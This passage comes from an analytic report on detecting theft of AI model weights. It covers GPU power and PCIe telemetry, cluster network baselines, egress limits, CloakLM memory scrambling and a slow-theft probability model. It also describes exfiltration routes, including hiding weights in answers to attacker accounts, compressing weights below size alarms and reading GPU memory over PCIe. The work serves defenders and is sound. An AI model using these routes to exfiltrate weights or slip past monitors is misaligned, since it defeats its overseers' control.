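| Model loaded, no requests | A100, H100 and H200 | 73, 126 and 121 W per GPU | *LLM-PowerTrace* |
| Busy serving | Llama-3 70B on a node with four H100s | 2.8–2.9 kW for the node | Vercellino and colleagues |
| Stable training | Solar Open on 480 B200s | Over 99% GPU utilisation | Lablup |

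Idle power is not a reliable sign of whether a GPU holds a model, despite the gap between the first two rows. An H100 on another host, with its clock speed fixed, drew only 78 W with a model loaded.

Power rises with the number of active requests and then levels off. Past that point, extra requests make users wait longer but hardly change the power draw. A heavily loaded server therefore draws steadier power than a lightly loaded one, which jumps between idle and full work. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* tests, the timing of requests affected the shape of the power curve more than any other factor, including the model and the hardware. Sparse or bursty requests widened the range of a node's GPU power from about 20 W to 1,100 W.

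### Daily cycles, bursts and public data

Serving demand follows people's routines. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a serving centre using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and requests climbed after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and were fewer at weekends. Wilkins and colleagues fed a day of Azure coding requests into a simulated site with 240 servers. The site's power use peaked in the afternoon at 19% above the daily average.

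Demand is much harder to forecast over seconds. *Tropical* (2026), a proposal for scheduling requests, examined a public trace from the chatbot Kimi and found that token arrivals were extremely uncertain over short intervals. Prompt lengths varied more than answer lengths. *FineServe* (2026), a dataset of serving requests, shows that arrival patterns and lengths also vary with the model, its size and the task, so a baseline for one model may not suit another.

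AI coding agents produce another traffic pattern. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of this traffic, reports that agents build up very long prompts and that each tool they use can trigger another call to the model. Activity pauses while a tool runs or a person reads the result. Most older public traces record chat and simple code completion, so a detector trained only on those could mistake an agent's long session for something abnormal.

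A researcher who wants to study normal activity has several public datasets to choose from:

| Dataset | Contents | What is missing for theft detection |
|---|---|---|
| Azure LLM Inference | 44 million requests over nine days | GPU and network readings |
| BurstGPT | More than 10 million requests to an Azure service over 213 days | GPU and network readings |
| *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) | 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models over a year | GPU and network readings |
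| Acme | 880,000 jobs from Shanghai AI Lab over six months | Detailed power readings |
| MIT Supercloud | Power for each GPU, every 0.1 seconds, from mixed jobs | Labels for what each language model was doing |
| *LLM-PowerTrace* | GPU power every 0.1 seconds, with settings and request times | Storage and outgoing network traffic |

*LLM-PowerTrace* comes closest to what a detector needs because its data from serving on H100 and H200 GPUs also includes PCIe and NVLink traffic. But the data comes from controlled tests on small numbers of GPUs, so it doesn't include backups, restarts or engineers logging in, which are the events most likely to cause false alarms.

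### Traffic inside the cluster and traffic leaving it

Training produces heavy traffic between GPUs. Konishi and colleagues measured a job on 64 nodes and found that each of the eight network ports on its busiest node carried about 22.6 GB/s, counting both directions. That is about 180 GB/s for the node, so every 20 seconds it sent and received a combined 3.6 TB, the size of the example model. Each GPU on the node also averaged 502 GB/s over NVLink and 74.5 GB/s over PCIe.

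These figures vary a lot between ordinary jobs. In a second job, on 32 nodes, PCIe traffic was only 17.4 GB/s per GPU. Six of the ports on the busiest node carried 18.9 GB/s while the other two carried about 8 GB/s. A fixed PCIe traffic threshold that suited one job would fail on the other.

*NIXT* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring communication between GPUs, breaks down the traffic from training Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 GPUs. About 70% of the bytes crossed network cards, and the rest stayed on NVLink inside a node. Nearly all of the bytes came from two operations, ReduceScatter (58.5%) and AllGather (41.2%). In ReduceScatter, the GPUs add up their results and each keeps a part. In AllGather, every GPU collects the parts the others hold. In many training set-ups those parts are the updated weights, so it is normal for weights to move across the internal network during training.

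The timing of this traffic is regular. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured a 145-billion-parameter model and found that traffic switched on for communication and off for computation. The model's architecture and how engineers split it across GPUs were enough to predict which GPUs would exchange data. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable in broad outline but random in detail. However, the bursts can last less than a second, so port counts taken once a minute smooth them out.

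Serving can also move a lot of data internally. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, which means sending the KV cache from one to the other. For Qwen2.5-32B, the cache for each token takes up:

2 (keys and values) × 64 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 262 kB

A prompt of 2,000 tokens is about 9 kB of text, but its KV cache is about half a gigabyte.

Very little of this needs to leave the cluster. Public request traces record tokens, not outgoing bytes, so the outgoing traffic has to be estimated. To model how long a theft would take, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 100 million daily users who each receive an average of ten pages of text, or 30 kB, a day. The whole service would then send 3 TB a day, or about 35 MB/s. A single network port in the Japanese training job carried traffic at about 650 times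 that rate.

A real request trace, BurstGPT, also suggests that text answers need little bandwidth. The busier of its two standard replays in *LLM-PowerTrace* had 5.1 requests per second, with answers of at most 2,048 tokens. At about 4.5 bytes per token, the answers would come to less than 50 kB/s. Formatting and encryption add to that, especially when a service sends each token in its own message. Images, audio and video need far more. But a text-service node that sends gigabytes to the internet is doing something other than answering customers.

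A training job has even less reason to send data to the internet, since its checkpoints usually go to storage in the same data centre. Lablup's cluster carried GPU, storage and management traffic on three physically separate networks, so a large transfer on the management network would stand out even while the other two were busy.

### Are inference servers predictable?

Brown and colleagues argue that inference servers are easier to monitor than most computers because their behaviour is "predictable and narrowly focused". A server takes in prompts and returns answers in a consistent format, so simple packet checks could catch any other outgoing traffic. But they add that resource use in inference varies widely, which could hide an intruder's activity.

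An inference server does a narrow range of work, but the amount changes from second to second. In the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, a single server's power ranged from idle almost to its maximum over a day. The standard deviation of power was 58% of the average for one server and 13% for the whole site. The site-wide figure is lower partly because the simulation assumes that requests to different servers rise and fall at different times, whereas real bursts can hit many servers together. Theft from one node would also be hard to detect in a site-wide total.

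Much of a server's variation comes from the requests it receives. Wilkins and colleagues generated power curves from the number of active requests. For most models that use all their weights for every token, the total energy was within 5% of the measured value. The error was about 11% for two mixture-of-experts models, because the request count does not show which weights each token uses. This is a serious limitation, since many large models have this design.

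*LLM-PowerTrace* tested a similar formula on replays of BurstGPT traffic. The predicted power for each second had a median correlation of 0.83 with the measured power, so the request log explained roughly two-thirds of the variation. Activity that barely uses the GPU, such as copying a file, could easily go unnoticed in the remaining third.

This evidence supports Brown and colleagues' claim well for a server's outgoing traffic, which has a fixed format and a volume that depends on the number of tokens, but much less for GPU power and utilisation. An operator would have to compare those GPU readings with the request log, and even then a small deviation would mean little.

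### Dedicated and shared clusters

A cluster is also more predictable when it does fewer kinds of work. *SMetric* (2026) describes two clusters that served the same commercial coding agent and nothing else, each with at least thousands of GPUs or similar chips. One ran a model of about a terabyte, and the other ran a model of roughly 280 billion parameters. In a cluster like this, nearly every node should be doing the same job with the same model file, so a pod that runs anything else is easy to notice.

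Serving can be less uniform. The service in *A Year in LLM Serving* ran 9,174 models over a year, and an operator with that many models has to keep loading new weights and retiring old ones.

Research clusters are even harder to characterise. The Japanese cluster was a fairly simple case, because a single project had exclusive use of it to adapt two existing models to medical text. Even so, its jobs fell into very different groups. Jobs on 17 to 32 nodes, mostly long training runs, had a median GPU utilisation of 98.4%. The median was 23.4% for one-node jobs and 17.7% for two-node jobs. These small jobs included data preparation and model evaluation, and spent about 70% or more of their time below 20% utilisation.

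Single-node jobs made up 76.9% of all jobs but only 1.8% of GPU time. If a detector scores each job separately, most of its work, and probably most of its false alarms, will come from these small jobs, which are the least regular part of the cluster's activity. A platform shared by many organisations would be even more varied. The one that Jiang and colleagues studied runs hundreds of training jobs a day for hundreds of internal users and partner companies.

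Keeping the most valuable weights on dedicated nodes therefore makes sense, because a strict baseline is realistic there. But researchers' experimental copies may end up on the machines where unusual activity is hardest to recognise.

### Harmless events that resemble theft

Many routine tasks read or move a complete model. The table lists the measurement or record most likely to distinguish each task from theft.

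| Event | Why it looks suspicious | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint upload | A terabyte or more leaves the GPUs within a minute | GPU utilisation dips on all the job's nodes at once, and the data goes to the usual storage |
| Restart after a crash | Every node reads a full checkpoint | A failure came first, and the data flows from storage to the job's own nodes |
| New replica | A pod reads all the weights | The audit log shows a new pod, PCIe traffic runs into the GPU, and the pod then starts answering requests |
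| Backup | A long, steady transfer, often at night | The account, destination and schedule match earlier backups |
| Copy to another region | All the weights leave the cluster | The destination and account match an approved deployment |
| Evaluation job | An unfamiliar pod loads the weights and uses the GPU irregularly | The job's outgoing traffic is small, because it produces only scores and sample answers |
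| Debugging session | Someone opens a shell in a serving pod, and GPU readings may stop | The audit log identifies the engineer, and the switch port shows little outgoing data |

Traffic direction resolves several of these cases. When a model loads, PCIe traffic runs almost entirely into the GPU. During training, traffic is heavy both ways, so direction is less useful.

Transfer size can also help distinguish theft from normal activity. A full checkpoint of Solar Open is about 1.3 TB, so a transfer of 204 GB would not match a normal save but would match the weights alone. This check works only if the file keeps its original form, and a legitimate transfer can be the same size because engineers also export weights without the optimiser state when they release a model. Jiang and colleagues note that one large training job can write several terabytes of logs a day. If an operator sends those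 logs to an outside service, the transfer could be larger than the model.

Debugging is hard to distinguish from theft because it changes several readings at once. An engineer may open a shell, restart a pod and run a profiler. A maintenance record explains most of this activity, but it can't rule out an insider who has a genuine reason to log in and also copies the weights. In that case, the number of bytes leaving the node is better evidence.

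Copying a model to another region is the hardest normal activity to distinguish from theft by measurement alone, because in both cases the same file leaves the cluster at a similar speed through the same gateway. Only the account, the destination and the approval differ, and an intruder may have taken over an authorised account. Operators can reduce the problem by sending every approved copy through one service to a short list of destinations, so that any other transfer of that size would need an explanation.

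## What trace would a theft of weights leave?

A thief can copy weights from the storage that holds the checkpoint or from the memory of the GPUs that run the model, or leak them bit by bit inside the model's answers. Each route leaves traces in different records. Few weight thefts have been publicly documented, so most entries in this table are based on how the systems work rather than on observed cases.

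| Record | Copy from storage | Copy from GPU memory | Slow leak in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation and power | No change | Little or no change | May stay normal |
| PCIe traffic | No change | Extra traffic out of the GPU | May stay normal |
| Network traffic | A large transfer out of storage | A large transfer out of the node | Volume may stay normal |
| Storage access log | A read of the whole checkpoint | Nothing | Nothing |
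| Kubernetes audit log | A new pod, or nothing if the thief works outside the cluster | A shell in a serving pod, or nothing if the thief logs in to the node | A change to the serving software, or nothing |

GPU counters register extra activity only in the middle column, and even there the main sign is PCIe traffic.

### Copying a checkpoint from storage

When a replica loads normally, PCIe traffic into the GPUs follows the read of the checkpoint, and GPU memory use rises by roughly the size of the model. A theft from storage involves the read but doesn't change the GPU readings. Those readings can still help a little, because an operator can use them to search for reads of a whole checkpoint that no GPU load follows. Backups and copies to other regions also fit this pattern, so the operator has to rule them out first.

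A thief inside the cluster needs a program to copy the weights and may start a new pod to run it. The thief has little reason to request a GPU for that pod, because copying doesn't need one and the pod would have to wait until one was free. Most pods that mount the folder with the weights run the model on a GPU, so a pod that mounts it without requesting a GPU is worth checking. Unless the audit log keeps the full text of requests, someone has to inspect the pod's settings before it disappears.

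Some reads look suspicious on their own, such as a read from an unfamiliar address or a read of an old checkpoint that no current job uses. These clues matter most when the thief uses a stolen storage password from outside the cluster, because the operator then has only the storage log and the count of bytes leaving the storage service as evidence.

### Copying weights out of GPU memory

Weights copied out of GPU memory normally travel over PCIe to the node's main memory, and from there to a disk or the network. Dedicated copying hardware on the GPU can do the transfer without the computing units, so GPU utilisation may not change, but the GPU's outgoing PCIe traffic should rise by the amount of data copied.

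Ordinary serving often leaves the PCIe link nearly unused. *CloakLM* reports that PCIe traffic peaked at about 6 GB/s while the model loaded and stayed low afterwards on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. A long outward transfer at 1 GB/s would stand out on a server like that.

The thief would also have to copy a large model from many GPUs. The 3.6 TB example model needs at least 45 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which means at least six nodes with eight GPUs each. Similar outward transfers from every GPU in a replica would be much stronger evidence of theft than a rise on one GPU.

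The thief's program may also show up on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* describes an NVML function that lists each program sharing a GPU through MPS and the memory it uses. An extra program on a GPU that should run only the model server is a reason to investigate. However, NVML cannot read PCIe traffic from inside a virtual machine that uses a virtual GPU, so some customers who rent part of a GPU could not monitor that traffic with it.

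Two attacks that *CloakLM* builds on show how much the trace depends on the thief's position. In TunnelS, a modified driver on another host reads GPU memory while the PCIe link is idle. The model keeps serving without interruption, so users would see no slowdown, but the bytes still cross PCIe. Hermes uses a physical device on the link to record the weights as they pass. It adds no transfer and leaves nothing in the system logs. Telemetry would show an ordinary model load, and only physical security could stop the theft.

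### Leaking weights inside ordinary answers

For the third route, Brown and colleagues assume that the operator inspects outgoing traffic, so an attacker on the model server has to hide the weights in answers sent to accounts the attacker controls.

Their figures show why counting bytes would reveal so little. The attacker controls at most 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users, and at most a tenth of the data in each text answer can carry hidden content. With 30 kB of text per user per day, that gives

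200,000 × 30 kB × 0.1 = 600 MB a day

The whole service sends 3 TB a day, so the hidden data makes up 0.02% of its traffic. Because the data is hidden in the wording of the answers, total traffic need not rise at all.

GPU load may also look normal, because the model is still answering requests. The extra accounts make up 0.2% of users, far less than the daily swing in demand. Hiding the data adds some computation, but Brown and colleagues don't measure how much.

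Evidence of the theft is more likely to appear outside GPU and network telemetry. The attacker has to alter the software that produces the answers, so comparing the server's files with an approved version could reveal the change. The operator can also recompute a sample of answers and compare them with what the server sent. The accounts involved may behave alike, which could be another sign.

### Processing the weights first

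A thief may compress the weights to shorten the transfer. Compression only helps before the weights leave, so it has to run on a machine inside the cluster or on one with a fast link to its storage.

Brown and colleagues compressed models by dividing the weights into small groups and replacing each group with the nearest entry from a short list of typical patterns, then repeating the process on the remaining error. After further training to repair the damage, a model of 1.5 billion parameters stored at 1.15 bits per weight scored 1.6 percentage points lower than the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Compressed to one sixteenth of its size, the 3.6 TB example model would take up 225 GB, and an alarm based on the size of the original file would miss it.

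But compressing the weights also leaves a trace, because finding the typical patterns takes computation and the results need space in memory or on disk. If the thief uses a GPU, GPU utilisation rises with no matching requests or training job. Work done on CPUs appears in the node's general readings, which a monitor limited to GPUs would not collect.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out this load and that a defender might notice it. They also think an attacker could keep it low enough to avoid an alarm. They tested neither possibility, so the detection rate is still unknown.

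### An experiment on the L40S

In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) tried to measure the trace that copying from GPU memory leaves. They propose a separate chip, stacked on an AI chip, that would monitor its counters and sensors, but their experiment did not test one. It used NVML readings that software collected without administrator rights from L40S GPUs in a university cluster.

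Ten times a second, the software recorded 20 measurements, including power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation and PCIe traffic. Each of six conditions ran for 300 seconds. In earlier runs on shared GPUs, other users' jobs had produced 99% utilisation on a GPU that was supposed to be idle, so the researchers reserved each GPU for a single program in the reported runs.

The simulated weight theft repeatedly copied a 1 GB block from the GPU to the node's main memory, with no computation. The paper labels this condition "DDoS", which usually means flooding a service with requests, but describes it as a simulation of covert weight exfiltration.

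| Condition | What ran | Mean power | SM utilisation | SM clock | PCIe traffic out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing | 44.6 W | 0% | Varied from 0 to 1,755 MHz | Not given |
| Training | Constant multiplication of large matrices | 348.9 W | 99.7% | 1,478 MHz | Not given |
| Inference | A two-layer network with 40-millisecond pauses | Under 90 W | 0% | 2,520 MHz | 627 KB/s |
| Mining | A program meant to resemble cryptocurrency mining | 87.2 W | 0% | 2,422 MHz | 41 KB/s |
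| Copying | Repeated 1 GB copies to main memory | 33.6 W | 0% | 210 MHz | 603 KB/s |
| RowHammer | Repeated reads meant to corrupt neighbouring memory | 237 W | 100% | 2,520 MHz | 752 KB/s |

The GPU in the copying run drew 11 W less than the idle GPU and was cooler, at 25°C against 29.8°C. Benda and colleagues conclude that low power and PCIe traffic together are "uniquely diagnostic" of copying, but that neither is enough to identify it alone.

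That conclusion is based on plots in which the averages for the six conditions sit apart. The researchers did not train a detector and test it on new runs, so there is no detection rate or false positive rate. Even in their own data, individual readings from the first 30 seconds of training overlapped with readings from inference.

PCIe traffic alone clearly can't distinguish theft from inference, because the simulated inference sent slightly more data than the simulated theft. Clock speed and power separated those two runs, but the inference program was much smaller than a real language model. If both of its layers were 2,048 by 2,048, it had about 8 million weights, while even a small language model has billions. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* includes a broader sample of normal activity, with 264 runs of real language models, from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3,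 on several types of GPU. However, it is about detecting hidden training, so it doesn't provide the missing test for copying weights.

### Does the PCIe reading make sense?

The traffic figure for the copying run is far too low. NVIDIA's data sheet for the L40S lists a 16-lane PCIe 4.0 link with 64 GB/s for both directions together. This agrees with HotHardware's *PCI Express 4.0 Specs Released Doubling Bi-Directional Bandwidth To 64GB/s*, which gives the standard's speed as 16 billion transfers a second. Each transfer carries one bit per lane, so the limit in one direction is

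16 billion × 16 lanes ÷ 8 bits per byte = 32 GB/s

Real copies don't reach the limit, but 603 KB/s is about 53,000 times below it. At that rate, copying the 1 GB block once would take almost 28 minutes, and the GPU was supposed to copy it repeatedly within 300 seconds.

*CloakLM* is a more realistic comparison because its experiments used the same model of GPU. Extracting 48 GB took about 45 seconds. That rate, just over 1 GB/s, is roughly 1,800 times the reading in the copying run.

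NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.PciInfo* confirms that the figure is in KB/s. NVML's 20-millisecond readings, taken ten times a second, cover a fifth of the time, so they could miss a brief transfer. But they do not explain the gap, because a program that copies without stopping should be in the middle of a copy at almost every one of the run's roughly 3,000 readings.

A mistake in the units wouldn't explain the problem either, because non-stop copying should have produced by far the most outgoing traffic in any unit. It came third among the four conditions with a reported figure, behind the toy network and RowHammer. RowHammer works on data in the GPU's own memory and shouldn't need to send much to the host.

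The power reading is also hard to explain. Benda and colleagues attribute the low power to the lack of computation, but an idle GPU isn't computing either, and it isn't driving a PCIe transfer. The readings may have come from different cards of the same model, so differences between cards or in cooling could account for some of the 11 W.

The 33.6 W power draw, 210 MHz clock and very little traffic look more like a GPU at rest than one sending gigabytes. Perhaps the copy loop failed or barely ran, or the software recorded a different GPU from the one doing the copying. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Operators should not treat power below idle as a sign of theft until somebody repeats the run and compares the bytes copied with the bytes counted.

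The mining run raises a similar doubt. According to the paper, it used the same matrix multiplication as training, yet utilisation was 99.7% during training and 0% during mining. Under NVML's definition of utilisation, a constant calculation should not read as zero. The 87 W recorded at 0% utilisation could equally come from a GPU with a program loaded and waiting for work.

Benda and colleagues concede that counters and sensors may miss "stealthy, low-footprint threats like passive data exfiltration". They expect other parts of their proposed design to detect these threats, but did not test those parts.

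### Copying from a GPU that is serving users

Even if a repeat of the experiment confirmed that copying makes a GPU unusually quiet, the result would apply only to an otherwise idle GPU. The weights of a commercial model usually sit on GPUs that are answering requests. That work raises power, utilisation and clock speed, and the copy would not bring them back down. A difference of 11 W would be lost in a node whose GPU power can vary by more than 1,000 W as requests arrive.

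The copy might also hardly change the model's response times. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the speed of a newer PCIe 5.0 link at 64 GB/s, about 2% of the speed at which a high-end GPU reads its own memory. Even a copy at the link's full speed would leave most of the memory bandwidth free for generating text.

Outgoing PCIe traffic is then the main GPU reading left, and some servers normally produce a lot of it. In long conversations, the KV cache of intermediate results can outgrow the GPU's memory. *Unified KV Pooling to Accelerate Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes how serving software then moves part of the cache from the GPU to main memory, and then to disk. Stolen weights would take the same path. The software brings the cache back when it needs it.

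Loading a saved cache can move more data than copying a whole small model. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* gives the example of a short question about a 65,000-token document. To answer it, Llama-3.1-405B has to load 33 GB of saved cache over PCIe, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 GB. The transfer takes about half a second and the calculation for the question takes 12.8 milliseconds, so the computing units are idle for most of that half second. Heavy PCIe traffic with little computation is therefore routine on servers that load saved caches this way, although copying weights would probably look similar.

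An operator could still distinguish cache transfers from weight theft by looking at more than the transfer rate. Cache transfers depend on the requests, so the request log should roughly predict their size. Much of the cache also returns to the GPU later, unlike stolen weights. The comparison is imperfect because software discards some saved caches without reusing them. Telling them apart would be simplest on servers that keep the whole cache in GPU memory, where any sustained outward transfer would need another explanation.

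The theft can also be detected on the network, because the thief can't use weights held in a node's main memory until they leave the node. A server that generates text sends little outgoing traffic, even when its GPUs are busy.

### Making copied memory useless

*CloakLM* takes a different approach: it tries to ensure that weights read from GPU memory are worthless to the thief. Serving software normally places each layer's weights in large continuous blocks, in the order in which the model uses them. Someone with a raw copy of the memory can use that order to rebuild the model. CloakLM disrupts this in three ways:

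1. It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer show how they fit together.
2. It scatters the weights across the GPU's physical memory in 2 MB pieces and can rearrange them later. The serving software keeps the map and runs the model as usual.
3. It sends harmless dummy traffic over PCIe, which slows copying and obscures the real transfers.

The researchers tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with Llama and Qwen models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it cut the share of address ranges backed by continuous physical memory from 91% to 2%. In about eight hours, the researchers could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy without the defence, but not even 64 MB with it. With the dummy traffic, extracting 48 GB took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. CloakLM did not slow down answer generation, but it added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to model loading.

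This protects against a thief who reads the memory from outside the serving system, as in TunnelS. An intruder who controls the serving host can read the map and put the pieces back in order, a case the researchers exclude. CloakLM also does not protect a checkpoint in storage. The eight-hour test used only one method of reassembly, which tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. Another method might do better, and the researchers expect attackers to adapt.

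CloakLM's dummy traffic can also interfere with monitoring, because it can bring a PCIe link close to its limit, which would hide the outward transfer that a theft detector needs to find. The other two measures work without the dummy traffic, so an operator who relies on PCIe readings should leave it off.

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark for tracing stolen weights, which makes tiny changes to one layer to encode when and where that copy of the model was running. Adding it took a tenth of a second on an A100, and they could still read it without errors after training the model further. If each server's copy has its own watermark, investigators who later find a stolen model could tell which server it came from, even if no monitor detected the transfer. The researchers have not tested whether a thief who knows about the watermark could remove it.

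## How much time does a detector have before the weights are gone?

A thief who copies weights over a network can't finish sooner than the network allows:

minimum time = size of the copy ÷ permitted egress rate

Egress is traffic that leaves a protected environment. Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits, so the 3.6 TB example model is 28.8 trillion bits.

| Copy | At 100 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
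|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 TB, the full example model | 288 seconds | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 225 GB, the same model at a sixteenth of its size | 18 seconds | 30 minutes | 2.1 days |
| 14 GB, a model of 7 billion parameters | 1 second | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

A detector can prevent the theft only if detection and response together take less time than the transfer. At 100 Gbit/s, a flow record covering ten minutes of traffic would arrive after the full model had gone. At 1 Gbit/s, the same record would arrive early enough, but storage logs that take a few hours to arrive might not, especially if the thief had compressed the weights.

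The response also takes time, because somebody has to read the alert, rule out a backup and cut the connection. Turning the formula round gives the highest egress rate that an operator can afford:

highest safe rate = size of the copy ÷ (detection time + response time)

If detection and response together take four hours, the egress limit is 2 Gbit/s for the full model and 125 Mbit/s for the 225 GB copy. An automatic block would respond within seconds, but every false alarm would interrupt a legitimate transfer. A low egress rate gives the operator time to gather more evidence before acting, so a high false positive rate is easier to tolerate.

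An egress limit still needs a detector. Without one, a limit of 10 Mbit/s only lengthens the theft of the whole model from five minutes to 33 days.

### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth (egress) from the environments that hold its model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Most follow established practice, but Anthropic calls the egress limits "experimental" and "preliminary".

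Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The company benefited early because setting any limit required it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

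The account gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. It also excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats these protections are meant to stop.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still lists controls against weight theft among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, April 2026), which two Anthropic employees helped write, is about tightening egress limits and calls such limits a promising defence.

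The draft SL5 standard is the closest thing the wider industry has to a common position. SL5 Task Force's *About* page says that security engineers from leading AI laboratories take part in the group's technical work. SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, the part of the standard on outgoing bandwidth, applies its hardware cap only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the operator needs other controls.

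### How much capacity is spare?

A busy service may not meet that condition. In *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. An egress limit set exactly at customer demand would therefore let out a whole model's worth of data in one day. A reader's comment under the post puts both at 1 to 10 TB, counting the text from a single data centre. These are rough guesses from public statements, but the two quantities seem similar in size.

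Earlier estimates were more favourable to the defender. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, suggested that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, or perhaps a few orders of magnitude more. At the low end of that range, an operator could make theft over the network impossible by capping total output below the size of the weights. If Rinberg's figures are even roughly right, a cap can delay the theft of a heavily used model but not prevent it.

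The limit may buy more time than the one-day figure suggests. When another reader asked Rinberg whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, Rinberg agreed that they would. A thief who used the full capacity would leave none for customers and cause an outage. How fast a thief can copy the weights unnoticed therefore depends on the spare capacity (the limit minus real demand), plus however much customer traffic the thief could displace before anyone investigated.

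The service from the previous section sends 3 TB of text a day. If the operator sets the limit at twice the average demand, a thief could use the spare 3 TB a day to send out the full example model in 29 hours, or the 225 GB copy in under two. If the limit is only 20% above average demand, the full model would take six days and the smaller copy nine hours.

Demand also changes during the day, so a fixed limit high enough for the afternoon peak leaves a thief more room at night. Rinberg points to limits that allow short bursts but set a hard cap on the total over a longer period, such as a day. An operator could also tie the limit to the number of tokens the servers generate, which would keep the margin small at all hours, but only if the thief couldn't alter the token count.

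The limit has to cover the whole site as well as each machine. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a 72-GPU node serving the language model DeepSeek-R1 needs to send about 1.4 MB/s:

72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes per token = 1.44 MB/s

At that rate, 3.6 TB would take 29 days to leave one node. A thief who controlled 1,000 such nodes and took a different piece of the model from each would need 42 minutes.

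Sarbakysh and Moskvin studied how to use network limits to prove that nobody is secretly training a large model, but their measurements also help set a margin. On two small nodes with two A100s each, traffic from serving text, images and short videos stayed below 1 MB/s. Images came closest, peaking at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. Loading the model exceeded the limit, but capping only outgoing traffic would avoid this, provided that the storage holding the weights is inside the boundary.

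### Making legitimate traffic smaller

The operator can lower the limit without hurting customers if the answers take up less bandwidth. Greenblatt proposed putting a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. Both copies predict each next token of the answer, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the predictions. Better predictions reduce the amount of data that has to cross.

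Rinberg and colleagues tested this compression on real chatbot conversations. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reduced the text to 18% of its size, counting each uncompressed token as about two bytes. Adding small modules trained on particular subjects reduced it to about 10%. On mathematics and coding problems, asking the large model to rewrite its answer more briefly before compression reduced it to 3–4%, although the customer then gets a different text.

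At 1 TB of text a day, a 1 TB model takes at least one day to send out. Reducing the rate to 10% extends that minimum to ten days, and reducing it to 3% extends it to about a month.

They also tried an extreme version in which the large model sends only yes-or-no answers to ten questions from a small model. On harder tests, this fixed 7% to 38% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, which isn't reliable enough for a commercial service. The ordinary method also requires the two copies of the weaker model to produce exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can garble everything that follows.

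Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave upload limits a 25% chance of cheaply preventing all theft over the network and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence. The second estimate has held up better, because Anthropic now uses egress limits and a heavily used model probably sends out far more data as text over its lifetime than its weights contain.

### A model of slow theft

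Brown and colleagues calculate how likely a thief is to succeed by hiding weights in ordinary answers to accounts under the thief's control. Their model has two equations:

T = M*c* / (EN*s*)

chance of success = (1 − *p*)^T

- T is the number of days the theft takes.
- M is the size of the model in bits before compression, here 2.88 × 10¹³.
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression: 1 for no compression, 1/32 for 32-fold compression.
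- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day, which is 240,000 for ten pages of text.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day, at most 200,000.
- *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, at most 0.1.
- *p* is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any given day, which they set at 0.001.

For text alone, the thief removes 4.8 billion bits a day, the 600 MB from the previous section. Removing the uncompressed model takes (2.88 × 10¹³) ÷ (4.8 × 10⁹) = 6,000 days, more than 16 years. The chance of going undetected for that long is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.25%. With 32-fold compression, the theft takes 188 days and the chance of going undetected rises to 83%.

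| What the average user receives each day | Compression | Time needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | None | 6,000 days | 0.25% |
| Ten pages of text | 32-fold | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | None | 118 days | 89% |
| Text and one image | 32-fold | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | None | 5.9 days | 99.4% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 32-fold | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |

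A 1.5 MB image is 50 times larger than the day's text, so sending one image makes more difference than 32-fold compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest using separate systems to produce images and speech and send them to users, so that the servers holding the language model's weights need only enough bandwidth for text.

The chance of success depends heavily on *p*, the daily chance of detection, and no measurement supports the value of 0.001. Brown and colleagues call it "highly situational" and assume that attackers would keep their activity low enough to stay near it. If *p* were 0.01, the 188-day theft would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%.

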